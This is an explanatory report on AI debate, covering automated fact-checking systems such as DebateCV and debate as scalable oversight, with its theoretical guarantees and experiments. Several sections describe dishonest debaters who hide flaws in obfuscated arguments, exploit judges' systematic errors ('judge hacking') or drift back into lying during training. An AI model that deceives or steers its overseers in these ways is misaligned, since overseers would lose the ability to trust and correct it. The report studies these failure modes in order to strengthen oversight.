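# Whether AI debate makes verification more reliable, and how much human agreement is needed to validate its rationales

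## What debate, verdict and rationale mean in AI verification

AI debate is a way of checking answers in which AI systems argue over a question, usually on opposite sides and before a judge who decides between them. The debaters are large language models, which are programs that produce text, and the judge can be a person or another model. Some researchers use debate to build automatic fact-checkers, while others hope it will let people supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. The judge gives a decision and often a written explanation, which can be good even when the decision is bad.

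### A claim about Nigeria

In his *Independence Day Address*, Nigeria's then president, Muhammadu Buhari (2020), said the country had more than 200 million people, 52% of them in urban areas. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check reviewed the speech two weeks later, and the database CIMPLE Explorer lists the rating as "credible". The statement also became a test item for machines. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, including "52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas".

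*Claim verification* means deciding from evidence whether a statement is supported, refuted or undecided, and the *verdict* is the resulting label. AVeriTeC has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last one covers statements that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Human annotators chose a label for every claim and wrote a justification for it. Researchers score systems against the annotators' label, which they call the *ground-truth label*. This label is still a human judgement, and agreement between annotators on the verdicts was 0.619 on a scale (kappa) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

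In *HerO at AVeriTeC*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) describe HerO, a checker that came second in a competition on these claims. It searches a store of web text, keeps the ten most relevant sentences and writes a question for each one to answer. A single language model then reads the ten question-and-answer pairs, writes a short justification and then gives a verdict. HerO wrongly judged the Nigerian claim "refuted". In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the mistake to an outdated figure, a 2008 urban share of 36%. HerO had also retrieved newer evidence for 52%, so the search had worked and the mistake came in weighing the evidence.

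World Bank data reported in Dataphyte's *Urbanisation in Nigeria has been on the increase in the past decade* support the president's claim, putting the urban share at 51.96% in 2020. What counts as "urban" is still open to some argument. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *A selection of charts from our new Urbanization page*, presents estimates that replace each country's own definition with a uniform one based on satellite imagery. On these estimates, nearly one in two Nigerians lives in a city, and towns and suburbs form a separate category. The 52% figure therefore looks slightly high if only cities count as urban, but probably low if towns are included.

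### The same claim as a debate

Suppose two models debate the claim using the same retrieved evidence. This exchange is invented, but the roles are those of DebateCV, the debate system that He and colleagues built. The *debater* for the claim cites the 2020 estimate and points out that "current", in a speech of October 2020, means 2020. The debater against the claim cites the 36% figure. In the next round, the first debater objects that a 2008 figure cannot settle the share in 2020, and the second argues instead from the definition of "urban". A *judge*, which He and colleagues call the Moderator, reads the exchange, ends it once the arguments start to repeat, and gives the verdict "supported". The verdict comes with a *rationale*, a written justification that some papers call an explanation: the latest estimate is about 52%, the 36% figure is twelve years older, and the opponent offered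 no rival number for 2020.

Debate is attractive because no part of HerO is designed to make the best case for the claim, so a decisive sentence among the ten can go unused. In a debate, one side is likely to lose unless it cites that sentence. But the judge still has to recognise the better argument, and two fluent advocates can make a clear matter look doubtful.

### Two lines of work with one name

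The older line of work concerns how to supervise AI models. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, which stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for such cases. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passports and has only one point to assess at each step. Irving and colleagues explicitly assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training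 systems to win should train them to be honest, and after training they could answer questions without a debate. Mathematical proofs show what the game can achieve with an idealised judge and perfect players, but whether human judges are good enough has to be tested by experiment. This report calls the proposal *debate as oversight*, because a weaker judge supervises stronger systems by having them argue against each other.

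Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used debate to improve models' own answers in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they usually settle on one answer. No human judge takes part, and no copy has to defend an assigned side. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 77% for a single copy to 85%. However, the copies can still agree on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

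*Synthetic debate* comes from multi-agent research and means machine-generated debate transcripts that serve as training data or as a working part of an automatic checker. He and colleagues place DebateCV among multi-agent systems, cite Du and colleagues as forerunners, and take the idea of opposing sides from meetings in which fact-checkers at the American site PolitiFact challenge each other's ratings. Their goal is a more accurate fact-checker. They use the vocabulary of oversight, with opposing debaters and a judge who rules on the merits, but a good score for DebateCV can't show that people could supervise a more capable AI through debate. No person judges its debates, and its Moderator learns from claims for which human fact-checkers have already supplied the right verdict.

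### What "reliable" should mean

Debate makes verification more reliable if verdicts are more often right and if people can notice the wrong ones. Given ground-truth labels, the share of right verdicts is simple to count. Noticing errors is harder to measure, and one approach is to ask judges how sure they are. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human judges divide their belief between two answers and scored them with the formula

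score = log₂(probability on the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

Ignoring the number of rounds, a judge who puts 90% on the right answer loses about 0.15 points, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer loses about 3.3. At 60%, the losses are about 0.7 and 1.3. This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, and over many debates judges do best by reporting how confident they really are. Judges are *calibrated* if the answers they hold with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues found their judges fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident where they were most certain. This is a problem because people are least likely to recheck a confident verdict.

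It also matters whether a judge's errors are approving wrong answers or rejecting right ones. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write that perhaps the most important thing in training is for a weak judge to notice when the stronger model is wrong. A judge who approves everything will score well if the model is usually right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a reason to treat the two errors differently: approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. When debate helped in their experiments, it mostly reduced the number of wrong answers that judges approved.

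A rationale can help people notice errors if it includes enough detail. For example, a reader couldn't spot the mistake in "Refuted, because 36% of Nigerians live in urban areas." If the rationale added "in 2008", the reader could see that the verdict wrongly relies on a figure from that year.

### Four questions about a rationale

Asking whether a rationale is "good" runs together several things that need different tests.

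1. Is the verdict right? The test is a comparison with the ground-truth label. HerO's "refuted" fails it, however well the accompanying text reads.
2. Does the evidence support the rationale? The sources must contain what the rationale attributes to them, and the conclusion must follow. The 36% figure may be perfectly sound for 2008 and still be no basis for a conclusion about 2020.
3. Is the rationale *faithful to the debate*, meaning that it reports accurately what the debaters argued? If neither debater mentioned the World Bank estimate, a rationale that credits one of them with it fails here, even though the estimate exists.
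4. Is the rationale *faithful to the decision*, meaning that it gives the considerations which actually produced the verdict? A judge model might lean towards "supported" because its training text contained the 52% figure, and then offer a debater's argument as its reason.

A rationale can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the affirming debater forgets the newer estimate, so the judge rules against the claim. The rationale could report the exchange and the judge's real grounds accurately, even though the verdict is wrong. HerO produces its justification before its verdict, so the justification can influence the verdict, but the order doesn't guarantee that it does.

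In evaluating DebateCV, He and colleagues asked raters how clearly and fully a rationale presented its evidence, which relates to evidential support but doesn't quite test it. They also asked how far a rationale would "accurately summarize and reflect the debate", which directly addresses faithfulness to the debate. Neither question tests whether the rationale is faithful to the decision. For some of DebateCV's training data, the Moderator's verdict was wrong, so another model received the debate and the correct label and wrote a justification for that label. These rationales may describe the debate accurately, but they cannot describe how the Moderator decided, because the Moderator had reached a different verdict.

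### Compared with what?

The human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right in 84% of debates, whereas without help they would have been close to guessing. They were choosing between two answers to a question about a story they had not read, and in 91% of debates they started out 45% to 55% confident in each answer.

Judging with no debate is the plainest comparison. Kenton and colleagues call it direct question-answering: the judge sees the question and the two possible answers, and chooses. For tasks that involve a hidden text they add a version in which the judge can read the text. A debate that beats the unaided judge has conveyed something useful. One that matches the judge who has read everything has lost little along the way, which is a much harder standard. For the Nigerian claim the hidden-text problem doesn't arise, since HerO already had both figures, and the fair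 no-debate judge would be one who reads the same ten sentences with no advocates. If that judge picks the newer figure unaided, the debate has added only cost. (The label needs some care across papers. Elasky and colleagues use "direct QA" for asking a model to solve the problem itself, and their nearest equivalent to a no-debate judge is one who sees the problem and a proposed answer but no arguments about it.)

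Debate may beat an unaided judge simply because any adviser gives the judge more to go on, so *consultancy* serves as a control for whether the opponent makes a difference. In consultancy, a single model, or a single person in Michael and colleagues' main experiment, argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time and doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round contained as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model learns to sound right to people who cannot check it. Judges were right 74% of the time with consultancy, compared with 84% with debate. For the Nigerian claim, the consultant would argue for 36% in half of the sessions, with no opponent to mention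 the newer figure.

Because a coin flip assigns the consultant's answer, a judge who sides with the consultant in a fixed share *f* of cases, whether or not the consultant is right, has an accuracy of 0.5*f* + 0.5(1 − *f*), which equals one half for every value of *f*. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for something false half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, a judge who always agrees will score 80% with no discernment. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison, but its accuracy can reflect the consultant's ability rather than the judge's, so the judge's discernment should be checked on cases where the consultant chose wrongly.

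Multi-agent debate needs yet another control, because several models exchanging several rounds of text use far more computation than one model answering once. A fair test compares debate with a majority vote over independent answers that uses the same amount of computation. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains from multi-agent debate to the voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison across 23 models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three tasks that left room for improvement. It had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers from the same model, and on one of the three tasks voting scored 2.3 points higher.

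## Mathematical results on when a judge can trust a debate

Researchers prove results about debate by replacing the human judge with a simple procedure and the debaters with players who always make their best move. They can then work out who wins every possible debate, which no experiment could do. Irving and colleagues proved the first such result for AI debate in 2018. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory is an attempt to do without that assumption.

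### What perfect players can show a simple judge

In *optimal play*, each debater makes the statement that leaves it in the best position against the strongest possible reply. The judge is a program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough line between practical and impractical computations.

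On its own, H can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. With one adviser, it can also check solutions that it could not have found, such as the factors of a large number. Adding an opponent extends its reach further. If Alice makes a statement x and Bob gives a reply y, Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and 1 means that H rules for Alice. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". By a textbook theorem, formulas of this kind can express every question in *PSPACE* if the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. So for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge before whom the right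 answer wins under optimal play. The class includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go, which H could never calculate unaided.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19, so at least one count must be wrong. Bob picks a half he disputes, and Alice splits that half the same way.

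| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

After six splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 57 is prime. The judge sees that 57 = 3 × 19 and rules for Bob. The judge needed only to do some addition and check one number. Even a range up to a billion would take just 30 splits. If Alice had given the correct total, 18, all her counts could have been true, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

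The judge in this example still reads every split. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge could read and still decide correctly. Its measure, *Debate Query Complexity*, is the smallest number of bits the judge must look up in the input and the transcript. The paper keeps this number low with *cross-examination*, in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in the computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits for a computation of s steps, and three more bits for that step's result and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

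Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any question that debate can settle efficiently, and must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. Their figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input is this minimum. If checking the debate takes n² steps, their formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few. But these are bits of a formal computation, and a person may take hours to form an opinion on whether a study is sound. They leave open how to count questions about human values, and whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

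### A flaw that nobody can find

The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie holds in the prime-counting game, because Bob can count the primes himself and see which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues regard whether it holds in any real setting as an empirical question. The premise can fail when Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't find her error.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with Barnes's example of a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors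 into ten intervals and says of each that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob can only guess which. Alice then splits the interval he picks, and he has to guess again. The debate will almost certainly end on a number that isn't a factor, so the judge will rule for Alice.

Bob could describe the fast test if the rules let him present an argument of his own. In harder cases, he may have good reason to think that something in Alice's argument is wrong but no such proof. The judge can't take his word for it, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The problem also occurs outside number theory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments.

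### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One remedy, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check one by one. An honest Bob can then go through the steps and point to a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest side needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

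The proof treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. It also covers judges who disagree with one another. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters consider the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. For this to work, the overall conclusion must not be too sensitive to the individual judgements. A number K measures that sensitivity, and the judge needs on the order of K² human answers. The constant factor is large enough that, even with K = 1, the published protocol requires millions of samples of the disputed judgement, though proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary.

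The full written argument is the bigger burden. A programmer AI, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. Some correct answers may have no written argument that a person could check in full, and the theorem doesn't cover such answers.

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the debate short by having Bob estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim he has misjudged and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of his error, and a human judges the last subclaim.

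Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to choose a subclaim at random, and nine times out of ten she will pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats this in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Her reward is then almost zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

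Bob can also beat some sound arguments this way, by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. If a conclusion needs support from a majority of studies, and two thirds support it, ρ is only 4. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she raises. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

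When these conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium. This is a weak kind of equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response, and the protection against false arguments holds only on average over questions. The computation Bob needs also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims, the bound contains a factor of about a billion. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be so small that it would be hard to detect in noisy training. With ρ = 4 and ten levels of splitting, it is about one four-millionth of the maximum reward in the final round.

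*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these weaknesses. In its protocol, Bob can attack an argument for being too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and a majority would be enough to justify it. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and find an error about one time in four, without knowing beforehand which papers are bad. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can reject that argument as too sensitive.

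With d levels of splitting, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. Each run needs at most one human judgement, whereas checking every branch would take 99³, or about 970,000. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. If every step of an argument is essential, as in a typical mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the method no longer reduces the number of human judgements needed.

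Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while human judgement remains a black box. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every split, finding a false claim takes on the order of ρᵈ consultations of human judgement, including those Bob makes by predicting what a person would say. They therefore call the protocol *instance-optimal*, meaning that it needs about as few consultations as possible for each particular question. Improving on it fundamentally would require a new assumption about how human judgement works.

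A second debater may not always be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that a single untrusted model can prove its answer to a judge if the answer would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If the answer would survive 1% of the judgements being wrong, the judge needs to spot-check on the order of a hundred of them. Li and colleagues point out that such answers also score low on their own measure of sensitivity, although Chen and colleagues need the whole computation to be fixed in advance. So the opponent might not be needed for some of the questions where debate has its strongest guarantees. For computations where one wrong judgement can change the answer, a single model can't convince the judge efficiently in general.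 Doubly-efficient debate still can, if the human judgements are consistent and Alice can write out every step.

### When the judge is wrong

In all these proofs, the right answer is whatever human judgement would support if someone could apply it to the whole argument. In the caffeine example, Alice wins by predicting how many raters will call the study flawed, whether or not it is flawed. Asking more raters reduces the effect of chance disagreement, but it doesn't correct a misconception that most people share.

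Debate can make such an error more damaging, because the debaters influence which claim the judge ends up judging. For example, a judge might correctly classify every number from 1 to 64 as prime or not prime, except for 57, which the judge thinks is prime. If Alice falsely claims that there are 19 primes in this range, she can count 57 as the extra one and win. If she honestly claims 18, Bob can steer the dispute to 57 and beat her. The judge can therefore reach the wrong verdict every time because of an error about one number.

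Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a general argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Training might teach debaters to seek out those errors, which Voudouris and colleagues call *judge hacking*. Judges therefore need to perform well even on the worst claim that a debater can steer them to, because a good average doesn't guarantee much. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

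Diversity matters because adding jurors does not correct a misconception that most people share. If each juror has a 30% chance of misjudging a claim and the errors are independent, a majority of three jurors is wrong 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13%. But if the debater finds a claim that 60% of people get wrong, a majority of three randomly chosen jurors will be wrong 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%, so a larger jury is wrong more often. A diverse jury helps if its members have different misconceptions, because there are then fewer claims that most of them get wrong.

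Some evidence suggests that both worries are realistic. In the 196 trials in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) where one debater used a biased argument, human judges sided with that debater 121 times. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

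A judge's occasional random errors can matter when a protocol relies on repetition. Suppose the judge in Li and colleagues' protocol wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred, and Alice must win all 190 runs from the earlier example. If the errors are independent, an honest Alice will lose at least one run about 85% of the time. Having several judges vote on each claim could fix this, but only if their errors are independent of each other. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether debate still works when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

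Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2018, when they worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Besides majority votes, they suggested giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers changes to the debate itself, such as when to consult a person and whether to use counterarguments. But these changes have limits. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a computation too large to carry out in full. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may already give the wrong answer, and even a perfect shortcut would reproduce it.

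### The conditions behind the guarantees

| Result | Debaters | Judge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem (2018) | Unlimited computing power and optimal play | Follows a polynomial-time procedure without error | Anything in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | The honest side has polynomial time and predicts human judgements accurately | May vary at random, but the average judgement counts as correct | Has a full written argument that people could check; when judgements vary, the answer must not depend too delicately on them |
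| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Alice can answer every subclaim she raises; Bob may need much more computing power than Alice | Judges the final subclaim correctly | Has a stable argument; protection against false arguments is on average |
| Debate Query Complexity (2026) | Unlimited computing power and optimal play | Reads few bits, without error | Essentially anything in PSPACE |
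| Instance-optimal protocol (2026) | Alice can answer every subclaim she raises; Bob can work out how sensitive her argument is | Judges the final subclaim correctly | Has an argument with low sensitivity; the guarantee holds for each question |

None of these theorems applies to untrained debaters, such as language models that a developer has only prompted to take opposite sides. The theorems show that the honest side has a winning strategy, or how debaters behave at equilibrium, but a prompted model may not play that strategy or behave as it would at equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 proposal for how a developer might argue that a system is safe, therefore lists as a separate claim that the system "has become good at the debate game".

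Training might not lead debaters to optimal play either. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that two models training against each other would reach it. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while.

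## How synthetic debates are made, and how they differ from debate as oversight

DebateCV trains only its judge. Its debaters are an ordinary language model prompted to argue each side. Training the judge required thousands of debates about claims with known verdicts. No such collection was publicly available, and paying people to produce one would have been slow and expensive, so He and colleagues generated the debates by machine.

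### A DebateCV debate from start to finish

Two copies of GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model, act as the debaters, the Affirmative and the Negative, and receive the same evidence. The Affirmative opens by splitting the claim into its parts and citing evidence, with a web address for each source. The Negative reads this argument and replies. The Moderator, which has the same evidence, then notes what was new in the round, what each side's case is missing, and whether another round would add anything. If not, it writes a justification and picks a verdict. Otherwise the Affirmative answers the Negative and a new round begins. After three rounds the Moderator has to decide.

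Few debates get that far. In one test on 500 claims that He and colleagues had kept out of training, DebateCV's trained Moderator stopped about two thirds of the debates after one round and let only 19 reach a third round. In a one-round debate, each side speaks once, so the Affirmative never answers the Negative's objections.

The Moderator chooses among AVeriTeC's four labels, but neither debater argues for "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", so the Moderator has to infer these verdicts from the weaknesses of both sides. One test claim was that Daniel Andrews, premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. The Affirmative pointed to Chinese holdings of water entitlements, and the Negative replied that ownership didn't prove Andrews had approved any sale. The Moderator found no direct evidence of a transaction and correctly answered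 "not enough evidence".

The Moderator's false positive rate for this verdict was 25% before training and 0.4% after. He et al. suspect the initial rate was high because the Moderator tended to avoid contradicting either debater.

### SynDeC and the Corrector

The training data came from AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims, each with a label and evidence from human annotators. He and colleagues ran the untrained DebateCV on every claim. The Moderator's verdict matched the human label for 2,132 claims and differed from it for the other 936, or 31%.

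For the claims it got right, the Moderator's own justification became the training example. For the 936 errors, He and colleagues gave the transcript and the true label to another model, which they call the Corrector, and told it to justify that label from the debate. They named the resulting dataset SynDeC. Then they *fine-tuned* the Moderator on both groups, which means adjusting the model so that, after reading a debate, it becomes more likely to produce the verdict and justification in the example. (In an earlier version of the paper, they also used the Moderator's original wrong answers, as responses for it to avoid.)

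The Corrector is given the verdict and told only to justify it, with no option to reply that the debate supports a different label or none. Every final verdict in SynDeC matches the human fact-checkers' verdict only because He and colleagues used the human label wherever the Moderator got it wrong, so this agreement is not evidence that debate leads to the truth. The relevant figure is the Moderator's accuracy on its first attempt, which was 69% with evidence that people had already selected.

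He and colleagues argue that the corrected justifications are factually grounded, because humans supplied both the evidence and the verdict. This is good reason to think the label follows from the evidence, but it doesn't show that the label follows from the debate, because the debaters may have left out the evidence that decided the verdict. For example, another test claim was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for a baby born alive after an abortion. The Negative won by citing a duty of care in the law. Suppose it had missed that provision and had argued only that the other side's sources were weak. A Corrector told the claim is "refuted" would still have to explain why, either by making a poor argument sound decisive or by adding a fact neither debater had mentioned.

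One could test for this by asking the Corrector to justify each of the four labels from the same transcript. If readers who don't know the true label find the four justifications equally convincing, a convincing justification is not evidence of which verdict the debate supports.

A justification written with the answer in view can still be useful for teaching, like the worked solutions in a textbook. In one set of tests, leaving the corrected examples out of training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while leaving out the other examples lowered it by only 2. But the corrected examples are also the claims that the Moderator found hard, so their labels alone might have produced most of the gain. He and colleagues' comparisons don't separate the effect of the labels from that of the explanations.

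The Corrector also affects how to interpret the rationales DebateCV produces after training. The trained Moderator writes its justification before its verdict, as HerO does, but in almost a third of the Moderator's training examples, the Corrector had written the justification to fit a known verdict.

### Debate as a filter for training data

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses debate to filter training examples for guardrails, which are models that check whether a chatbot's output follows its operator's policy. There are no labelled examples to start from, so the program picks a label at random, along with a type of difficult case, and has a model write an example to fit. An Advocate defends the label and may never change its position. Two judges, one lenient and one strict, give their own labels. If both agree with the intended label by the end of the second round, the example joins the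 training set. Otherwise, the model rewrites the example to address their objections but keeps the label. After a fixed number of failures, the program discards the example.

One policy forbade giving out the GPS coordinates of individual employees. The program prompted the model to write a conversation that complied with this rule, but in the model's conversation the chatbot listed three named technicians with their exact locations. Both judges called it a violation in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the chatbot declined to locate the technicians and gave the coordinates of two service centres.

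When judge and label disagree, He and colleagues overrule the judge, while Mazza and Levi change the example until the judges accept it. BARRED's debates do check the examples. On one set of human-labelled test items, a classifier trained on the checked examples was 85% accurate, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked examples and 53% when a single model had criticised and revised its own examples.

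The experiment can't show how much of this came from the arguing, because Mazza and Levi did not test two judges voting independently, with no Advocate and no discussion. In nearly 70% of the 1,350 debates they analysed for one task, both judges accepted the label straight away.

Consensus among BARRED's judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5-mini both writes and judges the examples, so if it misreads a policy when writing, it may misread it again when judging. The Advocate's disagreement can also sway a judge, even though the Advocate's position is fixed. In a debate over whether an explanation of vaccine ingredients counted as health advice, one judge changed its label after noting that both other participants disagreed with it, but one of them was the Advocate, which would have defended its position whatever the text contained.

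The same idea works on answers to reasoning problems. *VeRA* (2026) compares debate with a single AI judge on 195 candidate answers, 137 of them wrong. The single judge accepted about 25 wrong answers per run, while debate accepted 3 and also rejected fewer correct answers. But debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

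Debate can also be used mainly to produce mistakes for a model to learn from. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to decide when to trust retrieved text and when to rely on what it already knows. The model answers a question, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a model of intermediate ability decides when to stop. Huang and colleagues then use the known correct answer, rather than the debate, to sort the attempts into ones to imitate and ones to avoid.

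### What changes when there is no answer key

Debate as oversight is for questions where nobody can do that sorting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* imagines an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, on problems that would take a person 5 to 15 days. A typical problem is how a program that operates a computer should store its context. The developers have no label to compare the answer with, and checking it themselves could take as long as doing the work. They would train the agent through debates that people judge, and continue this training while the agent is in use. In the paper's view, a strong safety argument of this kind isn't possible yet.

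He et al. use the truth to train the judge, whereas in debate as oversight the judge's decisions train the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried the second approach on questions about short stories. They first fine-tuned a judge model on verdicts people gave in earlier debates and consultancies, including wrong ones. Then they rewarded the debaters according to how confident the judge was in their side. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, although the debaters' reward never depended on the correct answers.

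The table compares DebateCV with the oversight proposal and with the experiments that researchers have run to test it.

| Condition | DebateCV | Oversight as proposed in 2018 | Oversight experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | A small language model, fine-tuned on human labels | A person, or a model that predicts the person's verdicts | People, or models standing in for them |
| Does anyone know the truth beforehand? | Yes, for every training claim | Not in the cases that matter most | The researchers do, and use it to score the judge |
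| Are the debaters stronger than the judge? | They don't need to be | Yes | Usually, through greater ability or access to a hidden text |
| Do the debaters train to win? | No | Yes, against each other | Usually not; Arnesen and colleagues are an exception |
| Do the debaters choose their side? | No | Yes, each gives its own answer | Sometimes; Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer |
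| What is the transcript for? | Teaching the judge and, in use, reaching a verdict | Deciding which debater to reward | Measuring how often the judge is right |

The experiments in the last column often depart from the proposal too. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters were a less capable model than their judge, and their only advantage was that they had read the story. DebateCV's debaters lack even that advantage, because the Moderator sees all the evidence. When He and colleagues replaced the debaters' model, GPT-4o-Mini, with the same small model that they had fine-tuned as the judge, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. This result is useful for building a cheap fact-checker, but it doesn't address the main difficulty for oversight, which is whether a judge can cope with debaters who know much more than it does.

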